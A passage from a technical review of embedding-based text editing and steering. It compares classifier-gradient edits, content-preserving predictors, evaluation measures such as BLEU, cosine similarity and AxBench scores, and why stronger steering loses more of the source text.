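The penalty also did not help the feedback stay relevant to the code. GPT-4o judged 71% to 74% of responses relevant with the penalty and 73% to 75% without it, depending on the target level. A second judge, Claude, found a larger gap in the same direction, with 66% to 67% relevant with the penalty and 69% to 77% without it.

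## Following a classifier's gradient while staying near the source

Feature gradients, Lee's method, needs a target value for every feature in the dictionary. Another kind of gradient edit has a single target, such as positive sentiment. A classifier reads the embedding and estimates whether the text has that attribute. The aim is to find the embedding closest to the source that the classifier accepts:

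$$\mathbf{z}' = \arg\min_{\mathbf{z}^*}\ \|\mathbf{z}^*-\mathbf{z}\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\mathbf{z}^*)=y'$$

Here **z** is the source embedding, $C(\mathbf{z}^*)$ is the classifier's output for a candidate embedding, and $y'$ is the target label. *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation* (Wang, Hua and Wan, 2019) uses this formulation to change attributes such as the sentiment of a review.

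A feature profile specifies what should stay the same, but the embedding can still move any distance. The nearest-point formula limits that distance without specifying what to preserve, so a short move that changes the tone of a restaurant review is as acceptable as an equally short move that changes the dish.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes a score $s=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}+b$ and converts it into a probability with the logistic function. All embeddings with the same score lie on a flat surface at right angles to **w**, so the shortest route to a required score *m* runs straight along **w**:

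$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \frac{m-s}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

This is addition with a strength fitted to each sentence. With a nonlinear classifier, the direction can differ from sentence to sentence as well.

How far the embedding must move depends heavily on how confident the classifier has to be. Suppose the classifier gives the source a 1% probability of being positive. The table shows the distance needed to reach other probabilities, relative to the distance for 50%.

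| Required probability | Required score | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 2.5 |

Going from 50% to 99.9% therefore multiplies the move by 2.5, although the classifier already favours the positive label just past 50%.

### Small weights first, then stop

Wang and colleagues' autoencoder compresses a sentence into a vector without trying to separate its content from its sentiment. They train a classifier on these vectors, then keep the autoencoder and the classifier fixed while editing. Their search procedure, Fast Gradient Iterative Modification, works as follows:

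1. Start at the source embedding with the smallest weight ω from a list.
2. Calculate the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the embedding, and take a step against it: $\mathbf{z}^* \leftarrow \mathbf{z}^*-\omega\,\nabla_{\mathbf{z}^*}\mathcal{L}\big(C(\mathbf{z}^*),y'\big)$.
3. If the classifier's output is now within a threshold *t* of the wanted label, stop and decode the embedding.
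4. Otherwise, multiply ω by a decay factor below 1 and take another step.
5. If the permitted steps run out, return to the source and try the next larger weight.

The decay limits how far each starting weight can move the embedding. With a decay factor of 0.9, for example, the weights of all the steps add up to at most ten times the first one. A small starting weight may never move the embedding across the boundary, so the procedure needs a list of starting weights.

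Each step follows the gradient of the classifier alone and does not account for distance from the source. The edit stays small only because the search tries small weights first and stops at the first embedding that passes. Further steps would raise the classifier's confidence but also move the embedding further from the source.

The result only approximates the nearest acceptable point. If the classifier is nonlinear, the gradient changes direction along the way, so the path can curve. A large step can also go well past the boundary before the procedure checks the threshold.

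On Yelp reviews, Wang and colleagues reached the intended sentiment in 95.4% of outputs. The outputs had a BLEU score of 24.6 against human-written rewrites and a perplexity of 46.2.

NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and published the reviews of the submitted version, which describe a comparison with eight earlier models. One reviewer found the improvement in human ratings more significant than the improvement in automatic scores, but could not tell whether the same three people had rated every model. Another objected that the paper used examples instead of a BLEU score to show how well the autoencoder reproduces unedited sentences. Without that score, it is unclear how much of the lost content is due to the edit rather than the autoencoder.

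### Raising the weight from 1 to 6

Wang and colleagues also ran the edit with weights from 1 to 6 to see whether the weight controls how strongly the text changes. In one example, the review "really good service and food" did not change at a weight of 1. At 3, it had praise and criticism in the same sentence, and by 5 the edit had fully reversed the opinion.

The middle result resembles the half-converted review that Shen and colleagues got from their weakest sentiment vector, in which the customer loves the food but will never come back. When a review praises two things, an edit can reverse one and leave the other, so partial sentiment may mean that some claims have flipped rather than that the writer has become less enthusiastic.

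On the test reviews, BLEU rose and then fell as the weight increased, while perplexity barely changed. At high weights the decoder still wrote natural sentences, but they had less in common with what a person would have written, so fluent output doesn't prove fidelity.

One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that these trends amount to control over the degree of an attribute. The reviewer argued that a single weight in an objective has no obvious link to changes in the intensity of particular words, such as from "funny" to "hilarious". The weight also multiplies a gradient whose length depends on the classifier and the sentence, so a weight of 4 need not move an embedding twice as far as a weight of 2.

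### Adding a content predictor

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Revision in Continuous Space*, add protection for the source to the gradient itself. They use a variational autoencoder and train two kinds of predictor on its embeddings. Attribute predictors estimate properties such as sentiment or length, and a content predictor estimates which words the decoded sentence will contain. Each step follows both:

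$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{z} - \eta\Big(\sum_j \nabla_{\mathbf{z}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attr},j} + \lambda_c\,\nabla_{\mathbf{z}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{words}}\Big)$$

The constant η is the step size, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much keeping the listed words matters. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues list only the nouns of the source, because the edit should replace words like "delicious". The search ends when the attribute predictors are confident enough or after a maximum number of steps.

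They report three settings, which differ in $\lambda_c$ and in the confidence required. The table compares their Yelp results with human rewrites and with "delete and retrieve", an earlier system that removes sentiment words and writes a new sentence using a retrieved example. An output counts as successful if it scores at least 3 out of 5 for sentiment, content and grammar. Seven people rated outputs for 50 sentences.

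| Output | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Nouns kept (%) | BLEU against human rewrites | Successful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited original | 0.1 | 22.9 | 100 | 42.4 | – |
| Human rewrite | 91.8 | 76.9 | 78.5 | 100 | 78 |
| Delete and retrieve | 89.5 | 96.1 | 74.0 | 24.9 | 54 |
| Liu, favouring content | 88.2 | 26.5 | 77.4 | 21.8 | 66 |
| Liu, balanced | 92.3 | 18.3 | 69.3 | 18.8 | 72 |
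| Liu, favouring sentiment | 95.7 | 20.6 | 61.5 | 17.9 | 60 |

From the first to the last of Liu and colleagues' three settings, accuracy rises by 7.5 points and the share of nouns kept falls by 15.9 points. The human judges preferred the middle setting. They rated the three settings 3.0 to 3.2 for content, below the 3.5 for delete and retrieve, so the higher success rate comes largely from better grammar. On Amazon product reviews, the three settings succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 28% for delete and retrieve and 60% for human rewrites.

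The unedited originals match the human rewrites better than any system's output does. This makes the initial rise in Wang and colleagues' BLEU curve a little puzzling, since a weak edit should stay close to the original and score well. Perhaps the gain from replacing a few sentiment words outweighed the damage at first, but checking this would require knowing how closely their autoencoder reproduces a sentence without any edit.

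One edited review shows how detail is lost. The original praises a restaurant's pizza and its ranch dressing, and all three edited versions express the intended complaint. The version favouring content criticises the pizza and keeps the ranch, the balanced version replaces the ranch with "bruchetta", and the version favouring sentiment drops the side dish.

Liu and colleagues also tested the content predictor separately.

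| Words to keep | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Word overlap with source (%) | Nouns kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 12.6 | 33.2 | 43.4 |
| All words | 92.8 | 19.4 | 36.3 | 60.2 |
| Nouns only | 93.4 | 19.8 | 35.7 | 68.6 |

Listing the nouns preserved a quarter of them without reducing accuracy. The edit without a content predictor produced the most fluent text but kept the fewest nouns, further evidence that fluency can rise while fidelity falls. Raising $\lambda_c$ from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the share of nouns kept from 68.6% to 73.6% but lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 88.7%.

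A sentence's sentiment also seems to be harder to change when the embedding stores the sentence in more detail. The KL loss, a term in the variational autoencoder's training, roughly indicates how much information the embedding carries about its sentence. As the KL loss rose from 13.9 to 21.8 across three versions of the model, the share of nouns kept rose from 53.4% to 86.8% and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 84.7%.

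Adding targets also reduces how much of the source's wording survives. When Liu and colleagues required only a new keyword, the outputs had 39.2% word overlap with the source. Overlap fell to 24.5% when they also required a change of sentiment, and to 18.8% when they required twice the length as well. Some of that last drop is unavoidable, because a sentence twice as long must contain words that the source lacks.

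### Both methods on the same test

*Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning* (Fan, Li and Wei, 2022) compares the two methods with the paper's own method and with older systems. The table gives the Yelp results. Three people rated content from 1 to 5 for 100 outputs in each direction of the sentiment change.

| Method | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Perplexity | BLEU against human rewrites | BLEU against source | Content rating |
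|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based word replacement | 83.7 | 85.7 | 18.0 | 57.4 | 2.76 |
| Delete and retrieve | 85.0 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 36.8 | 2.83 |
| Liu and colleagues | 85.9 | 47.0 | 8.2 | 18.6 | 2.98 |
| Wang and colleagues | 88.2 | 130.2 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 3.23 |
| Fan and colleagues | 91.0 | 100.8 | 12.2 | 34.5 | 3.61 |

Wang and colleagues' method does much worse here than in their own paper, where accuracy was 95.4%, BLEU 24.6 and perplexity 46.2. Fan and colleagues used the same type of autoencoder but edited with Adam, a general-purpose optimiser, so they may not have reproduced the original schedule of weights and stopping. Perplexity also depends on the language model used to measure it. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that the published figures depend on implementation details.

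Wang and colleagues' method does better when compared with other methods. It received the highest content rating of the earlier methods that Fan and colleagues had human judges evaluate. Rule-based replacement kept far more of the source's wording but was rated lower, because it tends to insert an opinion into an otherwise unchanged sentence.

### Other ways to stay close

Mai, Pappas and colleagues developed the idea into a trained mapping. Mai, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *Plug and Play Autoencoders for Conditional Text Generation*, train a network to move embeddings towards the wanted sentiment, then correct its output with Wang and colleagues' procedure. Their correction follows the gradient of a larger loss:

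$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{style}} + (1-\lambda_s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{content}} + \lambda_a\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The content term is the cosine distance between the edited embedding and the source. The last term uses a second network, trained to distinguish edited embeddings from those of real sentences, and penalizes edits that the network can easily identify. In their survey *Text Style Transfer*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020) say the main difficulty with editing embeddings is that a decoder can fail on vectors unlike any in its training data.

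On Yelp, at the settings with the highest accuracy, Wang and colleagues' procedure alone reached 94.9% accuracy with a BLEU score of 10.8 against the source. Mai and colleagues' full method reached 93.1% with a BLEU score of 18.1. The full method preserved more of the source's wording but was 1.8 points less accurate, and more than one part of it could be responsible for the difference.

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) uses a single classifier to steer a language model's hidden states towards several tones or debating styles at once. Its procedure also takes gradient steps with decaying weights. Several small steps improved steering smoothly, but several large ones could degrade the output.

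They choose the strength in nearly the opposite way to Wang and colleagues. For each combination of styles, they search for the largest strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rates the text as coherent. This makes the style as visible as it can be while the text stays coherent, but coherent text can still be far from what the model would have written without steering.

A stated distance limit reappears in Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA*, who search SONAR's embedding space for paraphrases of image queries that make vision models fail. The search uses reinforcement learning instead of a classifier's gradient. It samples embeddings around a centre **μ**, which starts at the source embedding **z**₀, and adds this penalty to its loss:

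$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sim}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,\|\boldsymbol{\mu}-\mathbf{z}_0\|^2$$

With the weight set to 50,000, moving the centre by 0.01 adds 5 to the loss. The penalty is only a rough guide to meaning. Zinkovich and colleagues found that one coordinate of SONAR's embeddings has a correlation of −0.96 with text length, so a distance penalty also discourages paraphrases that are much shorter or longer than the source.

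They check separately whether the meaning survived, rather than relying on the penalty. A paraphrase counts only if a language model gives it 5 out of 5, its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.825 in a separate embedding model, and its capitals and final punctuation match. To test this check, they labelled 310 pairs of queries by hand, including pairs from other methods. The check accepted 85% of the valid paraphrases, but a third of all the pairs it accepted were not valid.

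Some of the loss may come from SONAR itself, since encoding and decoding unedited queries from the same field gave a BLEU score of 72 out of 100. Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that their search cannot guarantee valid paraphrases and that some accepted ones may sound unnatural.

### Satisfying the classifier without changing the meaning

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, typically an image that looks the same to a person but receives a different label. Attackers often find the change by following the classifier's gradient while staying close to the original input, and Wang and colleagues edit an embedding the same way. The nearest embedding that the classifier accepts may therefore be one it misclassifies.

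Fan and colleagues object that both 2019 methods sometimes change the predicted sentiment of an embedding while the decoded sentence stays exactly the same. A strict distance limit can make this more likely, because it favours the shortest move across the classifier's boundary, whether or not that move changes the text.

Wang and colleagues themselves relate their procedure to the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers. Fan and colleagues credit Wang's paper with showing that an edit can turn into an attack. A NeurIPS reviewer thought the method was closer to activation maximisation, in which researchers follow a network's gradient to generate realistic images of a chosen class. The same kind of search can therefore produce meaningful changes if the decoder turns the resulting vectors into sensible output.

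The accuracy figures come from decoded text, which is the strongest evidence that most of the edits changed the sentence's sentiment. If an edit changes only the embedding classifier's output, the decoded sentence keeps its old sentiment and counts as a failure. With an accuracy of 95.4%, few edits could have failed this way.

That evidence doesn't rule out a cruder shortcut, in which the edit adds a word with strong sentiment and leaves the rest of the meaning alone. Wang and colleagues admit failures of this kind. *Investigation of Sentiment Controllable Chatbot* (2020) reports the same problem in a Chinese dialogue model, where gradient edits inserted "haha" to make a reply positive and "eliminate" to make one negative, and broke the grammar in both cases. A text classifier that relies on such words would count both edits as successes.

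Liu and colleagues correct the predictors by training them on the decoder's output. They decode random embeddings, label the resulting sentences with a separate text classifier, and retrain the sentiment predictor to predict those labels. This raised accuracy from 88.3% to 93.1%. The improvement suggests that the original predictor had classified embeddings as having the wanted sentiment when their decoded text did not.

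Fan and colleagues instead replace the classifier with one that compares an embedding with ten examples of the wanted sentiment and ten of the other. They also train the autoencoder to place sentences with similar content close together. To measure resistance to attack, they take the edits that left the text unchanged and calculate the share in which the predicted label also stayed the same:

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{\text{text and label unchanged}}{\text{text unchanged}}$$

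At the same overall rate of label changes, the comparison-based classifier did better on this measure. It raised accuracy only slightly, from 88.2% to 89.3% by itself and from 90.9% to 91.0% when added to the retrained autoencoder. In the second case, however, the BLEU score against the source rose from 24.9 to 34.5, so the edits kept much more of the original wording at about the same accuracy.

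## Measuring what an edit gains and what it loses

Some of the edits that Fan and colleagues tested changed how a classifier classified an embedding but left the decoded sentence unchanged. Whether such an edit succeeded depends on the measure. Papers on steering use words like "strength" and "success" for several quantities: the coefficient in the edit, the feature's activation when an SAE re-encodes the edited embedding, a classifier's classification of the decoded text, and a reader's judgment of the same text.

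The editor sets only the coefficient directly, such as the 2.0 in an edit that adds 2.0**d**. The coefficient specifies how much of **d** to add, but not what effect the edit has. The re-encoded activation describes an effect, but only as the SAE measures it.

A classifier run on the decoded text comes closer to the goal and can process thousands of outputs, but a single word can mislead it, such as the "haha" that a chatbot inserted to make its reply positive. Human readers notice such tricks, but reading is slow, and the human ratings of sentiment edits described so far cover only 50 to 200 sentences each. Many newer studies use a language model as the judge instead.

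### Fidelity to the vector, the wording and the facts

*A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (Toshevska and Gievska, 2021) describes evaluation as measuring how well the text preserves the content and how well it achieves the new style. Preserving content can mean that the edited embedding stays close to the source embedding, that the decoded text shares the source's wording, or that the text keeps the facts the edit was not meant to change.

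These measures can disagree. As an invented example, suppose the source is "The train to Hull leaves at nine" and the edit should make it nautical. The table gives four texts a decoder might produce, with plausible verdicts.

| Decoded text | Source words kept | Nautical to a classifier? | Nautical to a reader? | Place and time kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train to Hull leaves at nine. | 7 of 7 | No | No | Yes |
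| The train to Hull leaves at nine anchor. | 7 of 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The ship to Hull leaves at five. | 5 of 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| We sail for Hull at nine. | 3 of 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last text is what the editor wanted, but it keeps the fewest of the original's words. A measure of shared wording would rank the text with the wrong departure time above it. Embedding similarity may do no better, because sentences that differ only in whether they say "nine" or "five" usually have similar embeddings. Morris and colleagues' reconstructions of longer texts rarely matched the original wording even at a cosine similarity of 0.99.

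A more direct check is to write questions in advance, such as "Where is it going?" and "When does it leave?", and see whether the decoded text still contains the correct answers. Someone has to decide which facts the questions should cover. That is hard to decide for the train, because replacing it with a ship could be the purpose of the edit or an unwanted side effect.

Sentiment edits have the same difficulty. Toshevska and Gievska define style transfer as rewriting a sentence while keeping its explicit meaning, but they accept that changing the sentiment might change the meaning too. In one of their examples, a review that praises the food and complains of "horrible staff" and rude workers becomes "Great food, awesome staff, very personable and very efficient atmosphere!" The edit was supposed to reverse the opinion of the staff, but it also added a claim about efficiency that the original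 doesn't make. That addition would probably raise a sentiment classifier's score.

### A successful edit lowers similarity

Cosine similarity and BLEU against the source penalize every change, including the one the editor wanted, so an edit that does nothing gets the best score.

This happened in a comparison in *Unified Generation, Reconstruction, and Representation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They built EDDPM, a text autoencoder trained together with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic embeddings. To change the sentiment of Yelp reviews, they added or subtracted a mean-difference vector, as Shen and colleagues had. The table compares EDDPM with other text models and with GPT-4, prompted with 20 examples. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two columns before it.

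| Model | Round-trip BLEU | Sentiment score | BLEU against source | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentOps | 87.6 | 71.5 | 45.9 | 57.3 |
| Optimus-DAAE | 86.1 | 74.7 | 34.8 | 51.0 |
| GENIE | 58.5 | 20.8 | 55.2 | 33.9 |
| AR-Diffusion | 64.1 | 4.6 | 62.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 80.5 | 30.1 | 49.3 |
| EDDPM | 92.1 | 77.6 | 42.1 | 57.1 |

AR-Diffusion has the highest BLEU score after editing because its edits almost never worked. That score is only 1.4 points below its round-trip score, so nearly all the wording it lost was already missing before the edit.

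EDDPM's BLEU score is 50 points lower after an edit than after a round trip, but much of that drop may be the change that the edit was meant to make. In the Yelp results from *Revision in Continuous Space*, the unedited reviews scored 42.4 BLEU against human rewrites with the opposite sentiment, so people who do the task well keep about as much of the wording as EDDPM does. This comparison is rough, because the two papers may calculate BLEU differently and equal scores don't mean that the same words survived. An edit shouldn't be expected to keep every noun either, since the human rewrites kept only 78.5% of them.

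Some of the drop in cosine similarity to the source is also unavoidable, and the angles determine how much. Suppose the source embedding is at 90° to the feature direction, and the editor wants a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the feature, which is an angle of about 46°. The embedding has to turn by at least 44°, so its similarity to the source can't be higher than 0.71. If its similarity to the source ends up at 0.6, it has turned 53°, and only the extra 9° was avoidable.

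This correction is also flawed, because it doesn't detect interference with other features. Plain addition always turns the embedding towards the chosen feature by the shortest route, so it would get a perfect score even if it also strengthened a dozen related features. Finding interference requires checking those other features or the text.

### Comparing methods over a range of strengths

With any method, a stronger edit can make the feature clearer but preserve less of the original text. A fair comparison therefore requires testing each method at many strengths, plotting the gain against the loss, and comparing the losses at the same level of success. It also requires measuring what is lost when a sentence is encoded and decoded without an edit, so that a method doesn't look worse just because its decoder is weaker.

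Liu, Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and reported the best one for each model, presumably the one with the highest combined score. LatentOps and EDDPM have almost equal combined scores, 57.3 and 57.1, but EDDPM changed the sentiment more reliably, while LatentOps kept more of the wording. Because they reported only one strength for each model, we can't tell which model would keep more of the wording at the same sentiment score.

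Shen and colleagues' sentiment results at three strengths show how misleading a single best score can be. The geometric means of accuracy and BLEU are as follows.

| Model | ±**v** | ±1.5**v** | ±2**v** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 24.9 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 38.5 | 36.6 | 25.9 |

At their best strengths, the plain autoencoder scores higher than the denoising model, 39.7 to 38.5. But at that strength, the plain autoencoder produced "the food is entirely and beef". The denoising model's best strength gives much more fluent text but changes the sentiment less often, so the two scores come from very different edits. A full curve, like the one Wang and colleagues drew for weights from 1 to 6, shows such differences.

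Choosing the best strength on the same sentences used for the final score also inflates the result, because part of the chosen strength's advantage on those sentences is luck. *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering language models, avoids this by choosing the strength on half of its instructions and reporting the score on the other half.

### Editing search queries

O'Neill and colleagues compare methods over a range of similarities in an experiment on literature search. They took 50 real queries about machine learning and 50 about astronomy, and ran the same procedure on each:

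1. Retrieve the ten papers whose embeddings are closest to the query's.
2. Choose one of the query's active features at random and set it to zero. Choose an unrelated, inactive feature and set it to a random value between 0 and 5.
3. Retrieve ten papers with the edited query.
4. Show both lists to a language model, which has to pick from five options the features that the edit raised or lowered.

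For comparison, another language model rewrote the query's text to emphasise one topic and remove the other. O'Neill and colleagues plotted the judge's accuracy against the cosine similarity between the original and modified queries. Feature edits gave higher accuracy than rewriting across a range of similarities in both fields, and about 20% higher at a cosine similarity of 0.75.

Because this comparison holds similarity constant, neither method can do better just by changing the query more. But cosine similarity may favour the feature edits. A rewritten query's embedding shifts with every incidental change in wording as well as with the change of topic, while a feature edit moves the vector mainly along the two chosen directions. O'Neill and colleagues also used only features with very reliable labels, which probably made the judge's task easier.

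The judge measured only the gain, not whether the new papers still answered the rest of the query, so cosine similarity is the experiment's only measure of fidelity. O'Neill and colleagues note that a lower cosine isn't bad in itself, since changing a query makes it less similar to the original.

A separate test raised inactive features and lowered active ones by increasing amounts. Cosine similarity to the original query fell rapidly once the change exceeded 0.1, about the size of an ordinary activation in the paper's SAEs.

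Geometry alone predicts a similar curve, so 0.1 is not necessarily the point where the query's meaning starts to break down. When an edit of size α adds an unrelated direction to an embedding of length 1, the similarity to the original is 1/√(1 + α²), which barely changes at first and then falls faster, whatever the direction represents. By this formula, a similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an edit of about 0.88, more than six times an average activation. The feature edits that beat rewriting at that similarity were therefore probably far outside the normal range.

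O'Neill and colleagues decoded no text in any of these tests. This matters because a search engine returns the ten nearest papers for any query vector, even one so distorted that it resembles no real query. The titles of those papers are always fluent, but a text decoder has to write every word from the edited vector.

### Gains and losses in language models

Researchers have measured this trade-off more thoroughly when steering the hidden states of language models. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers made each steering vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and tested eleven strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 articles.

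Sentiment rose steadily with the steering strength. The summaries' focus on a chosen topic rose up to a strength of 2 but was lower at 5, because the text had become incoherent.

To measure the loss, Braun and colleagues compared the summaries with human-written ones and checked them for repetition and unlikely wording. For sentiment steering in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to the human summaries was stable at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and then fell. The intended change of tone could itself reduce similarity to a neutral human summary, but the stable scores suggest that this effect was small. Across all the models, quality dropped substantially at strengths beyond 2 in either direction.

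As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the edit, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then repeated words associated with the steering direction. Sentiment steering caused more inventions than readability steering did. Larger models kept their summaries coherent and faithful at strengths that badly degraded smaller models' summaries.

Prompting had almost no effect on quality. It gave weaker control than steering in small models and about the same control in large ones. Combining the two worked best at moderate steering strengths. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering at a strength of about 0.5 with a suitable prompt shifted sentiment as much as steering at about 1.5 without one. But at high strengths, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone did.

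*AxBench* tests far more features, with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept}+1/\text{instruction}+1/\text{fluency}}$$

A zero on any of the three scores makes the overall score zero, so a method can't make up for an irrelevant answer by adding more of the concept. With the best of 14 strengths for each concept, prompting scored 0.894 on average and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, scored 0.615. Adding a difference of means scored 0.239, and adding an SAE direction scored 0.165. Prompting scored much higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the SAE score hardly changed.

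As steering strength increased, relevance to the instruction fell steadily for every method. The concept score kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell. ReFT-r1 was the best steering method, with the highest concept score at any given level of relevance. It trains a vector both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. Steering vectors can evidently differ in how much they reduce relevance for the same gain in concept score, as well as in how strongly they steer.

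*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs because many of their features had poor labels. It labels features by matching their activations to the topic tags users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, then keeps those likely to affect the output. With these features, SAEs came close to the LoRA score on several sites, though prompting remained better.

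Most of the gap between steering and prompting disappeared when only the concept ratings counted. This suggests that the remaining difference in the overall score came mainly from less relevant or less fluent answers. Better labels improved the gain, but the steered answers were still worse in other ways. *Steering LLMs?* describes feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

The reply also tested the strengths more carefully, using 20 instructions for each feature and repeatedly splitting them into one set for choosing the strength and another for scoring it. It states that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, but the *AxBench* paper describes choosing one for each concept. The improvement is therefore more likely to come from the features and labels, or from less noisy tuning, than from letting the strength vary.

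The language-model judge is another source of error. It gave several answers a concept score of 0 even though they were close to the intended topic or fully matched it. In a small trial, Danish students were somewhat more generous than the judge on some scores. The trial showed no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

### What carries over to sentence decoders

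A steered language model still has its prompt, so in the summarisation study the model could draw on the article even while the steering vector pushed its hidden states towards a happier tone. A sentence decoder, however, receives only the edited vector. If an edit obscures the departure time of the train to Hull, the decoder has to fill the gap with something plausible.

Sentence decoders should therefore lose facts at weaker edits than language models do, but no common scale exists for testing this directly. In the summarisation study, Braun and colleagues added a difference of means to a hidden state, and a strength of 2 means they doubled that difference. In Lee's SAE, 2.0 is the value a feature is clamped to, so the two numbers can't be compared. Language-model steering also usually repeats the edit at every token, so its effects can build up as the text grows, whereas a sentence embedding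 is edited only once.

The pattern of damage seems more likely to carry over to decoded embeddings than the numbers. Shen and colleagues' denoising model also lost details before it lost fluency, as in "the food is gigantic". Separate ratings for the feature, the surviving content and the fluency would work equally well here. But *AxBench*'s relevance score would need replacing, because many different answers can be relevant to an instruction, while an edited sentence has to preserve the content of a particular source.

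### Comparison with prompting

Lee acknowledged in 2024 that editing embeddings was not yet competitive with prompting a larger model for general text editing. In Shardlow's work on simplification, GPT-3.5 also preserved meaning and fluency better than a network that edited the sentences' SONAR embeddings.

Liu, Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict it. GPT-4 changed the sentiment of reviews most reliably, but its combined score of 49.3 was below EDDPM's 57.1 because it kept the least wording. GPT-4 could repeat its input perfectly, so its low BLEU score doesn't come from a lack of access to the source. It may have rewritten the reviews more freely, as "We sail for Hull at nine" rewrites the sentence about the train. The scores don't measure whether it also dropped facts. A prompt asking for the fewest possible changes might have raised its scores, and newer models may follow such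 a prompt more closely.

O'Neill and colleagues' search experiment favours feature edits over rewriting for retrieving papers, not for producing text. No published study appears to have compared SAE edits of sentence embeddings with a current prompted model on the same texts, with readers judging both whether the feature changed as intended and which facts survived.

A study comparing feature edits with a prompted language model would have to decide what the model receives. If it receives the original text, it avoids the losses of encoding and decoding, which is an advantage whenever the text is available. If only the embedding is available, a fair comparison would decode the unedited embedding and ask the model to rewrite the result, so that both methods go through encoding and decoding once.

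## Why stronger steering loses more of the original text

In nearly every experiment so far, edits that made a feature clearer also lost more of the source text. Four mechanisms could produce this pattern. Changing one feature can change others. The edited vector can land in a region the decoder's training never covered. The added direction can outweigh the source. Text also changes in whole words, so a small move may do nothing and a slightly larger one may replace a whole phrase. All four can act on the same edit, but they lead to different predictions and need different remedies.

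### Interference with other features

Lee's explanation is that features which often occur together, such as the US government and economics, have overlapping directions, so a strong push towards one also brings out the other. The effect on any one overlapping feature grows only in proportion to the push. The number of affected features can grow much faster, because a feature counts as active only above some threshold. As an illustration, take 8,192 features, about as many as in Lee's dictionary, and give each one a random direction of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions. The cosine similarities between them follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√1024, or about 0.031. Suppose that every other feature starts at zero and switches on above 0.1. A push of size α then switches on each feature whose cosine similarity to the pushed direction exceeds 0.1/α, and the expected number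 is

$$N(\alpha) \approx 8191 \times P\!\left(Z > \frac{3.2}{\alpha}\right)$$

where *Z* is a draw from the standard bell curve. The last column of the table adds up how far these features rise above the threshold.

| Push α | Cosine needed | Features wrongly switched on | Total excess activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 450 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 1,700 | 120 |

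Doubling the push from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of false activations by about 80. At a push of 4, false activations exceed the threshold by only 0.07 on average, but there are so many that their excesses add up to 30 times the push.

Real dictionaries differ from this model, partly because trained directions overlap more than random ones. In the 8,192-feature SAE that Shin and Kim trained on E5 embeddings, the average absolute cosine similarity was 0.039, compared with about 0.025 for random directions. If the similarities still followed a bell curve, a push of 1 would switch on about 165 features instead of 6. But an SAE with separate encoder vectors can filter out some of the overlap, and a top-k rule limits how many features can be active at once.

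Rescaling matters even more. If a decoder rescales every vector to length 1, as Contra's does, the added part can't be longer than 1. In this model, even the strongest steering therefore activates at most about six features. But rescaling also shrinks the source's features. At α = 4, an activation of 0.3 falls to 0.07, which is below the threshold. So for Contra, the calculation predicts lost source features more than hundreds of unwanted new ones.

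Some of the features that change along with the steered one belong in the result, since a nautical text should mention ships. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which arises because the features are related in the data. The random-direction calculation covers only incidental interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that overlap between related words can help a model reconstruct its input, because each word's context adds to the right features.

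The feature families in O'Neill and colleagues' work suggest which other features to expect when one is strengthened. A broad parent feature and one of its narrower children were active together about 7 to 12 times as often as two children of the same parent in astronomy abstracts, but only 1.2 to 3.5 times as often in computer science. By analogy, a push towards "shipwrecks" should probably raise "nautical" too, but is less likely to raise "naval engineering".

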